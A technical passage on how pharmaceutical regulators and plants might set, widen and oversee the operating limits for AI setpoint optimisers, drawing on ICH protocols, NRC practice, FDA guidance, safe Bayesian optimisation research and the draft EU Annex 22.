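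A tighter limit on one setting may push an optimiser towards the edge of another's permitted range. With the temperature capped at 74 °C, the AI system might run every batch for the longest permitted reaction time. If the company tightens the range in its licence, going back to 77 °C later counts as widening it. The company can avoid this by tightening only the limit in the gateway.

### Agreeing the evidence in advance

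A post-approval change management protocol is an agreement between a company and its regulator about the evidence that a future change will need. One of ICH's examples concerns a second site for making an active ingredient:

1. The company defines the change and its boundaries. The chemical route, the control strategy and the impurity profile must all stay the same.
2. It assesses the risks and explains how it will reduce each one.
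3. It sets the pass marks. Three consecutive batches from the new site must meet the approved specification, and the site must have similar equipment and an acceptable inspection record.
4. The regulator approves the protocol.
5. The company completes the process qualification at the new site, makes the batches, starts stability studies and checks whether its risk assessment still holds.
6. It submits the results in a lower reporting category, or with a faster review, than the change would normally need. It reports the stability data later.

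The company still has to do the qualification work, but it waits less at the end, and nobody can change the pass marks after seeing the results.

ICH considers protocols suitable for many kinds of change, and its sample licence document mentions one for a wider range of batch sizes. The reactor's owner could propose a protocol for temperature. Suppose a purer raw material seems to raise the process limit from 80 °C to 81 °C. With the same 3 °C guard band, the highest setpoint could rise from 77 °C to 78 °C. The protocol might call for laboratory runs at 81 °C with several deliveries of the new material, a search for unknown by-products, and three full-size batches at 78 °C. If any of these checks failed, the highest setpoint would stay at 77 °C.

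Three passing batches are weak evidence by themselves, because at 95% confidence they are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63%. The protocol should therefore also set a pass mark for the measured impurity, well below the 0.50% at which a batch fails.

ICH's other example covers repeated transfers of biological medicines between sites, where the new product must fall within tolerance intervals calculated from the entire manufacturing history. Such an interval is typically meant to contain 99% of results, with 95% confidence. If the results are normally distributed, it extends about 4.4 standard deviations either side of the average for a company with ten past batches, and about 2.9 for a company with a hundred. The test is therefore easier for a company that knows less about its process, so a regulator might reasonably ask that company for a fixed limit as well.

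That protocol also excludes significant process changes made to increase yield or productivity. Most plants seeking wider limits for an AI optimiser would want them for those reasons, so they would need a protocol that covers such changes. They could also borrow from the sample licence document, in which the company promises to monitor dissolution in ten batches made near the longest permitted blending time. The reactor's owner could promise similar monitoring for the first ten batches at 78 °C.

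### Approving the method of calculation

Owners of US nuclear plants can redraw some operating limits without seeking approval each time. When a plant refuels, some of its limits have to change because the new core behaves slightly differently from the old one. These limits used to be in the technical specifications, so the owner generally needed a licence amendment for every fuel cycle.

The NRC's *Removal of Cycle-Specific Parameter Limits from Technical Specifications* (Generic Letter 88-16, 1988) let plant owners move these limits into a separate document, the core operating limits report, an approach the agency had first approved for the Oconee plant. The NRC had found that its reviews of the limits mostly confirmed that the owner had used an approved method and that the results respected the safety analysis. The licence still requires the plant to stay within the limits, names the approved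 methods for calculating them, and requires the results to meet every applicable limit in the safety analysis. The owner sends the NRC each report, including any mid-cycle revision, so the agency can follow how the limits change over the years, but the owner does not wait for approval.

In 2007, the NRC published a change to let owners of one design of pressurised-water reactor recalculate another group of limits in the same way. These limits help prevent a layer of steam from forming on the fuel rods, which would stop the water from cooling them properly.

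In the 1990s, NRC staff drafted criteria that would have let owners use an approved method without submitting a report to show that they were qualified to use it. According to NRC's *Issue 183*, the staff later decided that less oversight was not justified. They were concerned that owners might apply approved methods improperly, and cores that mixed different fuel designs had made the calculations more complex.

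The reactor's guard band would suit this approach. The approved formula would be:

highest setpoint = 80 °C − (thermometer error + overshoot + drift)

A better thermometer would raise the result above 77 °C, and heating trials that found more overshoot would lower it. The formula can therefore require a tighter limit as well as allow a wider one. It cannot change the 80 °C, which comes from the chemistry. A medicines regulator would have to agree to such a formula beforehand, and ICH's protocol examples do not go this far.

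### May an AI system propose new limits?

An AI system may propose limits, but in a US medicines plant they take effect only after the quality unit approves them.

FDA has already acted against a company that left this kind of work to AI. *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) is a warning letter, dated 2 April, to a Michigan maker of homeopathic medicines that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The company had also sold products without validating the process. It told investigators that it had not known validation was required because its AI agent had never mentioned it.

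The letter concerned documents, not live control of equipment. Besides the problems with AI, investigators found insects and filth in the building and products that had been released without microbial tests. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes an attorney who said the letter does not mean FDA opposes AI.

If the company resumes production and uses AI for such work, FDA wants an authorised person from the quality unit to review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The sensible reading is that a person must approve the limit of 77 °C, after which the AI system may choose 72 °C by itself. Read literally, the wording would cover every setpoint the AI system chose, but FDA's examples are procedures and specifications, and its 2025 draft guidance treats minor adjustments within approved limits differently.

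The reviewer needs to see the evidence behind a proposed limit, including results that count against it, and someone should repeat the calculation without the AI system. An AI system could safely have more freedom to narrow its range than to widen it. If it narrows the range to 68–74 °C after a run of odd readings, every setting it can choose is still approved. It could later raise the upper limit back to the approved 77 °C, but no higher.

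### Safe Bayesian optimisation

Some algorithms widen their own limits as they learn. Safe Bayesian optimisation begins with settings known to be safe and tries a new one only if a cautious estimate says that it will also be safe. After each trial, the program fits a statistical model to the results, usually a type called a Gaussian process. For any setting x, the model gives a best estimate μ(x) of the safety margin and a measure of uncertainty σ(x). In the reactor, the margin would be 0.50% minus the impurity. The program may try x only if the lower bound on the margin is at least zero:

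μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ 0

A larger β makes the search more cautious. The program avoids settings far from any tested setting, because σ is large there. Each good result reduces the uncertainty nearby, so the permitted region grows outwards.

#### The assumption behind the guarantee

No set of results can rule out a sudden change between a tested setting and an untested one, so the guarantee depends on an assumption about how smooth the process is. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues examined SafeOpt, a widely used algorithm of this kind, in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024). Its proof of safety requires an upper bound on a norm, which roughly measures how large and how uneven the true function can be. Engineers can rarely derive that bound from what they know about a process. In every implementation that Fiedler and colleagues knew of, β, which sets the width of the algorithm's confidence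 bounds, had been chosen by a rule of thumb, so the proof did not apply. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) gives 2 and 3 as typical choices and notes that they may still make a search usefully cautious.

*Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure that SafeOpt-type algorithms are safe in practice while they rely on this bound. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) shows how to estimate the bound from data instead of guessing it, and proves that the resulting algorithm is safe. However, the proof still needs assumptions about behaviour not yet observed in the data.

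Fiedler and colleagues propose an alternative that engineers can discuss more easily. It assumes a maximum steepness L, the most that the result can change per unit of the setting, and a maximum measurement error. Ignoring measurement error, the rule for the reactor would be:

highest next temperature = tested temperature + (0.50 − measured impurity) / L

Suppose a batch spends 60 minutes at its setpoint and the impurity grows ten times as fast for every 5 °C, as in the earlier examples. The engineers set L at 0.25 percentage points per degree:

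| Temperature tested | Impurity | Highest temperature allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| 77.0 °C | 0.12% | 78.5 °C |
| 78.5 °C | 0.24% | 79.5 °C |
| 79.5 °C | 0.38% | 80.0 °C |
| 80.0 °C | 0.48% | 80.1 °C |

The search slows as it nears the point of failure, just above 80.1 °C, and does not cross it. But if the engineers had estimated L from batches at 75 °C and 77 °C, where impurity rises by only 0.036 points per degree, the same rule would have allowed a jump from 77 °C to 87 °C. That batch would have contained about 12% impurity.

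Limiting each trial to a rise of 1 °C would prevent this. The batch at 78 °C would contain 0.19% impurity and still pass, and the 0.07-point increase in impurity would show that the assumed steepness was too low by half.

#### Results on real machines

The most detailed results come from particle accelerators. In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) tested several versions of the method at two Swiss facilities. On a proton accelerator, they adjusted up to 16 magnet settings to reduce particle loss from the beam while respecting 224 limits. The machine shuts off its beam if a reading crosses certain limits.

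In tests at low beam intensity, the versions with safety constraints kept a margin of 10% below each limit and caused no shutdowns. A version without safety constraints and a conventional search method each caused one. Limiting each step to 10% of a setting's range did not worsen the final result. A version with unlimited steps took about one and a half times as long because the machine had to settle after each large move.

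At full intensity, Kirschner and colleagues used an earlier configuration that had no safety margin and combined all 224 limits into one. Their main version finished two runs without a shutdown, but another version caused a shutdown after 110 steps. They suspect that the model's uncertainty estimates were wrong or that a noisy reading was very close to its limit. They also warn that no method can guarantee safety if the system behaves in a way the algorithm does not account for.

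An accelerator can run at a new setting every few seconds and recover from a shutdown. The reactor makes two batches a week, so 110 trials would take more than a year, and a failed trial could ruin a whole batch.

Evidence from process plants is thinner. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reviews 110 papers that tuned controllers on real hardware, though it is not meant to cover every publication. Sixteen of the papers used safe exploration, and eleven involved industrial or process systems, including machine tools, lasers, motors and a waste crane, but no chemical reactors. *Safe Bayesian Optimization in Process System Engineering* (Lee and Chanona, 2025) compares four methods on a standard reactor problem and finds that three of them, including SafeOpt, could not handle several safety limits at once, which a medicine almost always has.

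*A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) describes an approach that confines each search to a small region around the current settings. In a case study of a photobioreactor, which grows cells using light, the approach broke fewer limits than the alternatives, but that is not good enough for a product that patients will take.

*ECCBO* (Krishnamoorthy, 2024) avoids part of the problem by using an ordinary feedback controller to enforce the limit. The optimiser chooses a target for the limited quantity, such as an impurity of 0.30%, and the controller finds the temperature that produces it. This needs measurements fast enough for feedback control, which the reactor's 15-minute analyser may not provide.

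The safe region may also have shrunk since last year. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) shows that standard safe methods can fail when a drone's behaviour changes, even after the search has finished. When its algorithm detects a change, it returns to a backup controller, discards its old safe region and starts again. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) builds time into the statistical model instead. A plant could follow the first approach by returning to 70 °C when a supplier changes its process, then reopening the higher temperatures in steps.

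A medicines plant could not let such an algorithm widen the approved limits during production. It could run one in the laboratory, where a failed run does little harm, and use the results to support a formal proposal for wider limits. It could also let one decide how quickly batches move into the untried part of the approved range.

### How limits creep

Small widenings can add up to a process that nobody has tested. Suppose the reactor's owner raises the highest setpoint by half a degree each year. The plant makes three batches at each new limit and compares them with three at the previous one. The impurity follows the same trend as before:

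| Highest setpoint | Impurity at that setpoint | Rise since the previous limit | Rise since 77 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.0 °C | 0.12% | – | – |
| 77.5 °C | 0.15% | 0.03 points | 0.03 points |
| 78.0 °C | 0.19% | 0.04 points | 0.07 points |
| 78.5 °C | 0.24% | 0.05 points | 0.12 points |
| 79.0 °C | 0.30% | 0.06 points | 0.18 points |
| 79.5 °C | 0.38% | 0.08 points | 0.26 points |

If results vary between batches with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, a rise must exceed 0.082 points to be more than twice its standard error. The largest yearly rise is 0.078 points, so no yearly comparison shows a clear difference. After five years, however, the impurity has more than tripled and the guard band has shrunk from 3 °C to 0.5 °C, so an ordinary overshoot could take the contents past the process limit.

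An AI optimiser that keeps running at its limit can speed this up. Each new limit soon has a long record of good batches, which makes a request to move it another half degree look well supported.

Comparing each new limit with the original batches would have exposed the problem in the third year, when the total rise reached 0.12 points. The plant could also reverse the burden of proof by requiring evidence that the total rise is below a stated amount, such as 0.10 points. With three batches in each group and a precisely known standard deviation, a measured rise of 0.03 points would just pass at 95% confidence, and a rise of 0.07 points would fail.

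The original batches have to remain the reference for any new limits. ICH's site-transfer example calculates its tolerance intervals from the whole manufacturing history, which works well for a stable process. If a plant's limits have gradually widened, however, that history includes the later, less pure batches, so the interval widens too. The nuclear approach is more resistant to this drift because every time the owner recalculates the numbers, they must satisfy the same safety analysis.

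A cap on total widening helps when each comparison is too weak to detect a change. The reactor's owner could allow at most 1 °C of total widening before the plant must repeat the designed experiments and recalculate the guard band. The request form for a new limit should show the original value, every later change and the evidence for each. A reviewer asked to move the limit from 79.0 °C to 79.5 °C would then see that it started at 77 °C.

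## May the AI model change while the limits stay fixed?

The reactor's highest setpoint can stay at 77 °C for years while engineers retrain the AI model many times. The gateway and the clamp apply the same limit to every version, so none can set 78 °C. Retraining would need no new proof if the plant had shown that every permitted sequence of moves gives good product, but an ordinary envelope does not show that. Confidence in the process usually comes partly from watching how one particular model runs it, and a new model may run it differently.

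A static model keeps the same parameters during use. Engineers can replace it with a retrained version, but they test that version first. A dynamic model updates itself during use, and nobody checks each new version before it takes over. According to Müller and colleagues, it may update at a set time, after a set number of new data points, when measured performance changes, or after every data point. Whether a model learns during use is separate from whether a person approves its moves, so either kind can write setpoints straight to the controller or be limited to giving advice.

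### What a new version can do inside the old limits

Some parts of an approved range are usually safer than others. Suppose one batch in 1,000 fails at setpoints up to 75 °C, and one in 50 fails between 75 °C and 77 °C. Both rates would satisfy an envelope that requires a 95% chance of passing. If the old model uses the hotter part of the range for 2% of batches, about one batch in 725 fails. If a retrained model uses it for 40%, about one in 116 fails. At two batches a week, retraining would increase failures from about one every seven years to almost one a year, even though every setpoint stayed within its limits.

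Other evidence can lapse in the same way. The way the model tends to run the plant partly determines the overshoot that engineers measured in heating trials, the error margin in a safety filter and the expected number of demands on the 90 °C cut-off.

Differences between versions can also add up. If each monthly version runs the reactor 0.3 °C hotter on average than the one before, comparing neighbouring versions will show very little, but after a year the average will have risen by 3.6 °C. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend periodic reviews and retests that look for shifts across many versions.

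Retraining can also erase what a model learned from older data. Retraining on only the last 13 weeks of data covers 26 of the reactor's batches. If one batch in 50 uses material from a second supplier, there is a 59% chance that none of those 26 does. A model that controls the temperature well also leaves poor training data for the next one, because the temperature varies so little. If the spread of temperatures falls from 2 °C to 0.5 °C, an estimate of the effect of temperature from the same number of batches becomes four times as uncertain.

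When a patient complains about a medicine made eight months ago, investigators may want to know why the AI system chose 76 °C for that batch. Müller and colleagues want the plant to record which model version was active and which decisions it led to. They admit that it may be impossible to reconstruct how a model behaved at a given moment if it changes with every data point. A tablet press whose model updates with each two-minute adjustment could go through 240 versions in an eight-hour shift. For such models, they suggest saving interim versions and using the one nearest in time for the investigation.

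This loss is less serious if the gateway keeps a good log. The log still shows the temperature of every batch, which investigators need to judge the product. They lose the explanation for the choice, which they need mainly to prevent a recurrence.

### How a frozen model goes out of date

A plant keeps changing even when its AI model is frozen. Tanks foul, parts wear and suppliers change their processes, so a model trained on last year's batches gradually becomes less accurate. Müller and colleagues argue that, for this reason, ruling out dynamic models may itself introduce risk.

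A model can also fail when a company uses it at a new site. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, a column by the consultant Sachin Bhandari, describes a tool that classified quality problems by risk. It was trained on data from a plant that makes sterile products, then used at a packaging site. The tool looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every problem there as medium or low, including some that should have been high. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked reasonable on its own. Reviewers found the error only when they compared several months of ratings.

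There is a strong case for retraining the model, but not necessarily for retraining it continuously. If the best setpoint for the reactor drifts by 0.1 °C a month as the equipment ages, a model frozen for two years will be off by an average of 1.2 °C over that time. Retraining it once a year cuts the average error to 0.6 °C, and once a quarter to 0.15 °C. Quarterly retraining would remove almost nine-tenths of the error with four change-control files a year, and staff could test each version before using it.

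Faster changes are harder to handle this way, but many do not require retraining. A static model can respond to each delivery of raw material if the analysis of that delivery is one of its inputs. It needs retraining only when the relationship between the analysis and the best temperature changes. Dynamic models make most sense where that relationship changes quickly, in ways that no available instrument measures.

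### The European draft

The European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, published a draft annex on AI, *Annex 22*, in July 2025. It would apply to trained models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It covers active substances as well as finished medicines, so it would apply to the hypothetical reactor.

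Under the draft, critical applications should not use models that learn continuously and automatically during use, or models with probabilistic output, which may give different answers to identical inputs. The draft also excludes large language models. For a critical step, a plant probably could not use a system like the one Luo and colleagues tested, which retrained itself every day and sometimes experimented.

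The draft does not ban retraining. It requires the plant to document any change to the model, the surrounding system or the process, evaluate whether the model needs retesting, and fully justify any decision not to retest. A company could therefore retrain the reactor's model every quarter, as long as a person decided what to test and the new version stayed fixed until the next update.

To test the model, the plant would have to describe the full range of inputs the model will receive, including rare ones, and collect enough test data to cover them. The model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant needs to know how well its operators or its old controller performed. Nobody may use the test data to train the model, and the plant must record how many times it has used them. This record is very important for a model that engineers retrain often, because if they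 try twenty versions on the same test data and keep the one with the highest score, part of that score will be luck.

How much of this applies to a setpoint optimiser depends on how "direct" is interpreted. Müller and colleagues suggest examining a system in layers. On that view, an AI component that works inside a design space, with other controls behind it, might not count as critical. The argument has some merit, but a plant that relied on it would be taking a risk, because the AI system chooses the reactor's temperature, which is a critical process parameter.

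### A locked model or a controlled space?

Mullan and colleagues would lock a model before validation. Their example is a "smart system" for finding leaks in packages. During development, the software explores the possible test conditions, picks the best ones and proposes a threshold for passing. The plant then validates the result as a fixed calculation that staff can follow step by step.

Keeping the model fixed is the right policy for a measuring instrument. If the reactor's impurity analyser kept learning, a falling reading could mean a purer product or a changed calibration, and the plant might not be able to tell which. The same policy would also have a drawback for a setpoint optimiser, and a fixed analyser can reveal the optimiser's errors.

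Müller and colleagues propose that a model may evolve within a "controlled space", a set of numerical boundaries and rules for the model itself. The plant monitors the quality of the input data and the model's performance against those boundaries, and switches to a stable version if the model leaves them. They let each plant choose its own boundaries. For the reactor, engineers might keep a file of 200 past deliveries and run each new version on it to see what temperatures it would set. They could reject any version that differs from the original validated one by more than 1 °C on average, or that sets more than 75 °C for over a tenth of the deliveries. This check would have caught the change from 2% to 40% in the earlier example before the new version was used in the plant.

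The two policies conflict less than they seem to. A plant could lock the model in its analyser and let its optimiser (the model that chooses setpoints) change, because the locked analyser would then provide a fixed standard for judging the optimiser. The disagreement is over whether a person must approve each new version of the optimiser or can approve the rules for accepting new versions just once.

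### The EMA workshop

The consultation on the draft closed on 7 October 2025, and EMA (2026) counted about 1,300 comments. Industry groups asked for more flexibility, including the option to use large language models in critical applications with suitable controls. Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*, reported from a conference in April that many respondents preferred rules based on the risk of each use to outright bans on particular technologies.

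EMA responded by organising a workshop. The first day, 30 June 2026, was planned as an open session for experts to present evidence, and the second, 1 July, as a closed session for the group drafting the annex. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event lists the questions it put to the experts. Several go to the heart of the matter:

- How could the annex accommodate adaptive models, and how would a plant validate them?
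- How can guardrails remain effective when engineers retrain the model or its behaviour drifts?
- Are there critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough?

The question about guardrails is fairly easy to answer for a temperature limit, because the clamp at 77 °C works the same way whatever the model has learned. It is much harder to answer for a language model that writes a deviation report, because nobody can express "no invented facts" as a number. EMA discussed both kinds of system together, and it would be a pity if doubts about language models decided the rules for setpoint optimisers.

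EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry associations to lead all six topics in the open session. Martin Heitmann, who co-wrote Müller's article, was listed to lead the session on validation. EMA expects the workshop to produce a report, and the drafting group is free to disagree with what it heard.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026, but its *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting on data and AI give early 2027. On 4 November the annex was still a consultation draft, according to Pharmaceutical Online. A plant that installs an AI system now should be able to run it with a static model, in case the final annex keeps the exclusion.

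### The syringe line

Müller and colleagues give the most detailed account of a dynamic model in medicines manufacturing. Their production line runs around the clock, making plastic syringes for drug companies to fill. An injection moulding machine forms the parts, further stations process them, and automated stations inspect every syringe before packaging. Before the project, the line had no optimisation software, and its scrap rate varied widely and was sometimes high.

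They chose a dynamic model because the line changes in ways that are hard to list beforehand. Even within its specification, the plastic varies between suppliers and batches. Moulds and machines wear, so the line behaves differently in its sixtieth month than in its first. Replacing one part leaves its neighbours worn, which produces combinations of wear that the line has never had before.

The software reads hundreds of rapidly changing signals from the machines. The latest qualified version of the model uses them to recommend new settings, while a parallel process uses them to train the next version. Retraining can be more frequent at the beginning, when new suppliers and products bring new conditions. A recommendation that passes the range check goes to a person or, in closed-loop mode, straight to the machine's controller.

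Müller and colleagues divide the introduction of the software into four stages:

1. The software runs alongside normal production and its advice is not binding. Process experts compare its recommendations with what they would have done, and managers can estimate the benefit before they pay for full validation.
2. An experienced person accepts or rejects every recommendation. Staff see how each version of the model differs from the last, including which inputs have become more or less important. The plant also checks how well people review the recommendations, for example by going back over a representative set of cases.
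3. The plant automates the updating of the model. The software compares the new version's range of outputs and quality scores with those of past versions. It considers the new version for live use only if the process is running within specification and the quality score has improved.
4. Retraining becomes a fully closed loop. This stage was only planned, and Müller and colleagues leave it to further investigation.

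The acceptance rule in stage 3 is meant to stop the software from reacting to noise, but requiring only an improved score does not achieve that. Suppose the software retrains weekly and every version is equally good, so the scores differ only by chance. If a new version has to beat the best score so far, about three or four will be accepted in a year. If the software scores the old and new versions afresh each time, about 26 will be accepted. Some slightly worse versions will also be accepted. Requiring an improvement of at least two standard errors would cut the number accepted by chance to about one a year. Müller and colleagues do not state how large the improvement must be.

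#### The argument from inspection

The plant kept its existing inspection of every syringe, and Müller and colleagues conclude that the software has no direct impact on product quality. This is their main reason for accepting a changing model. They concede that the software cannot be qualified on a frozen data set, because the data and the countermeasures keep changing. The draft annex relies on a fixed set of independent test data, so the case fits the draft only if the model counts as non-critical.

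Inspection is good protection here, but it isn't complete. If it catches 99% of defective syringes and 1% of production is defective, about one syringe in 10,000 is defective and gets through. If a new version of the model doubled the defect rate, the number getting through would also double. The plant would notice this in its reject count, so that count should be one of the conditions for keeping a new version. Inspection also finds only the defects it was designed to find. A change in moulding conditions might leave stress in the plastic that cracks a syringe months later.

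The same argument would be harder to make for the reactor. A syringe line can discard one bad syringe, but the reactor mixes everything it makes, and a laboratory tests a few samples of the mixture. The syringe line also produces enough data to judge a new version of the model quickly.

#### The results

Output rose by 5%, and its variation between shifts fell by 30%. Operators also made fewer short stops to change settings by hand, which reduced the paperwork to write and review.

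Müller and colleagues do not report how long the study lasted, how often the software retrained the model, or how many new versions it rejected. They also do not say which stage the line was at when they measured these figures, or how much of the time it ran in closed loop. If the gains came from stage 2, a person was still approving every recommendation.

A more basic problem is that they compared the new software with no optimisation software, so a static model might have produced the same 5%. The plant could measure the retraining's contribution by running a frozen version and the current version on alternate days, as Luo and colleagues did with two controllers. The syringe line shows that a plant can, on paper, fit a dynamic model into a validated process with sensible safeguards, but not that the plant needed one.

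### Change plans for medical devices

Under American medical device rules, FDA can approve changes to a model before anyone makes them. Device makers often need a new marketing submission when they significantly modify a product. A predetermined change control plan lets them avoid this for changes FDA has already reviewed, as McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. FDA first issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024, and released the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm Knobbe Martens points out.

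Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*, lists the parts of a plan as they stood in the 2024 version: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. A similar plan for the reactor's model might look like this:

| Part of the plan | What it might contain for the reactor |
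|---|---|
| Planned modifications | Retrain the same type of model on new batches, up to four times a year. The inputs, the limits and the adjustment rule stay the same |
| Test protocol | Compare the new version's choices with the original's on 200 past deliveries, then let it advise operators for ten batches. Restore the old version if it fails |
| Impact assessment | Estimate the effect on impurity, on time spent above 75 °C and on demands on the safety system |

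Much of this would carry over. Engineers would have to set the pass marks before they saw the results and state which changes the plan does not cover, such as a new input or a different type of model. Those changes would go through ordinary change control. The quality unit would approve the plan once, then check that each update had followed it.

These plans have legal effect only under device law, so a drug maker cannot use one to change a manufacturing process. It may not need to, because a plant that retrains its optimiser often has nothing to submit to a regulator. It still has to satisfy its own change control and the inspectors who will read the file. If the model is part of the licence, the nearest tool is the ICH protocol for agreeing in advance what evidence a change will need.

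The testing is also different. A device that looks for tumours in scans can be tested on thousands of stored scans for which doctors know the answer, because its output does not alter the scan. A model's choice of temperature does affect the batch, so if the old version ran a delivery at 72 °C and the new one would have chosen 75 °C, no record shows how that batch would have turned out at 75 °C. The 200 past deliveries can show which temperatures the new version would choose, but the plant needs a simulator or real batches to learn whether those choices are good.

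To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one batch in 100 fails under a new version, the plant would need 299 real batches without a failure. The reactor would take almost three years to make them, and by then the plan would have allowed eleven more versions. The protocol therefore has to use measured impurity, which gives far more information per batch than a pass or a fail. It also has to rely on the evidence for the limits, so the plan can be no more reliable than the envelope.

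### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes planned changes from unplanned ones. It requires providers to assess a high-risk AI system before selling it or putting it into service. Article 43 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". For systems that keep learning, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

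This year's amendments did not change the AI Act's definition of a substantial modification. According to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. Retraining the reactor's model on new batches could easily be a planned change. Using the same model to decide when to trigger emergency cooling would alter its purpose.

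The Act is therefore more tolerant of continuous learning than the draft annex, but a medicines plant gains little from this because permission under the Act would not override the manufacturing rules, and many optimisers will not be high-risk systems anyway. An AI system intended solely for performance optimisation has no safety function, as described earlier. However, the amended definition of a safety component also covers a component whose failure would endanger people or property. An independent safety system that works whatever the optimiser does is a good argument that the optimiser falls outside that part of the definition. The European Commission has yet to write the detailed requirements for AI in machinery, which may or may not treat planned changes in the same way.

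Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. The amendments also clarified a grace period that could discourage retraining. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that if a type of high-risk system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, suppliers may keep selling it without extra obligations as long as its design remains unchanged. A supplier can be fairly sure of meeting that condition if it freezes its model, but if it retrains the model every quarter, it would have to argue that new parameters are not a new design.
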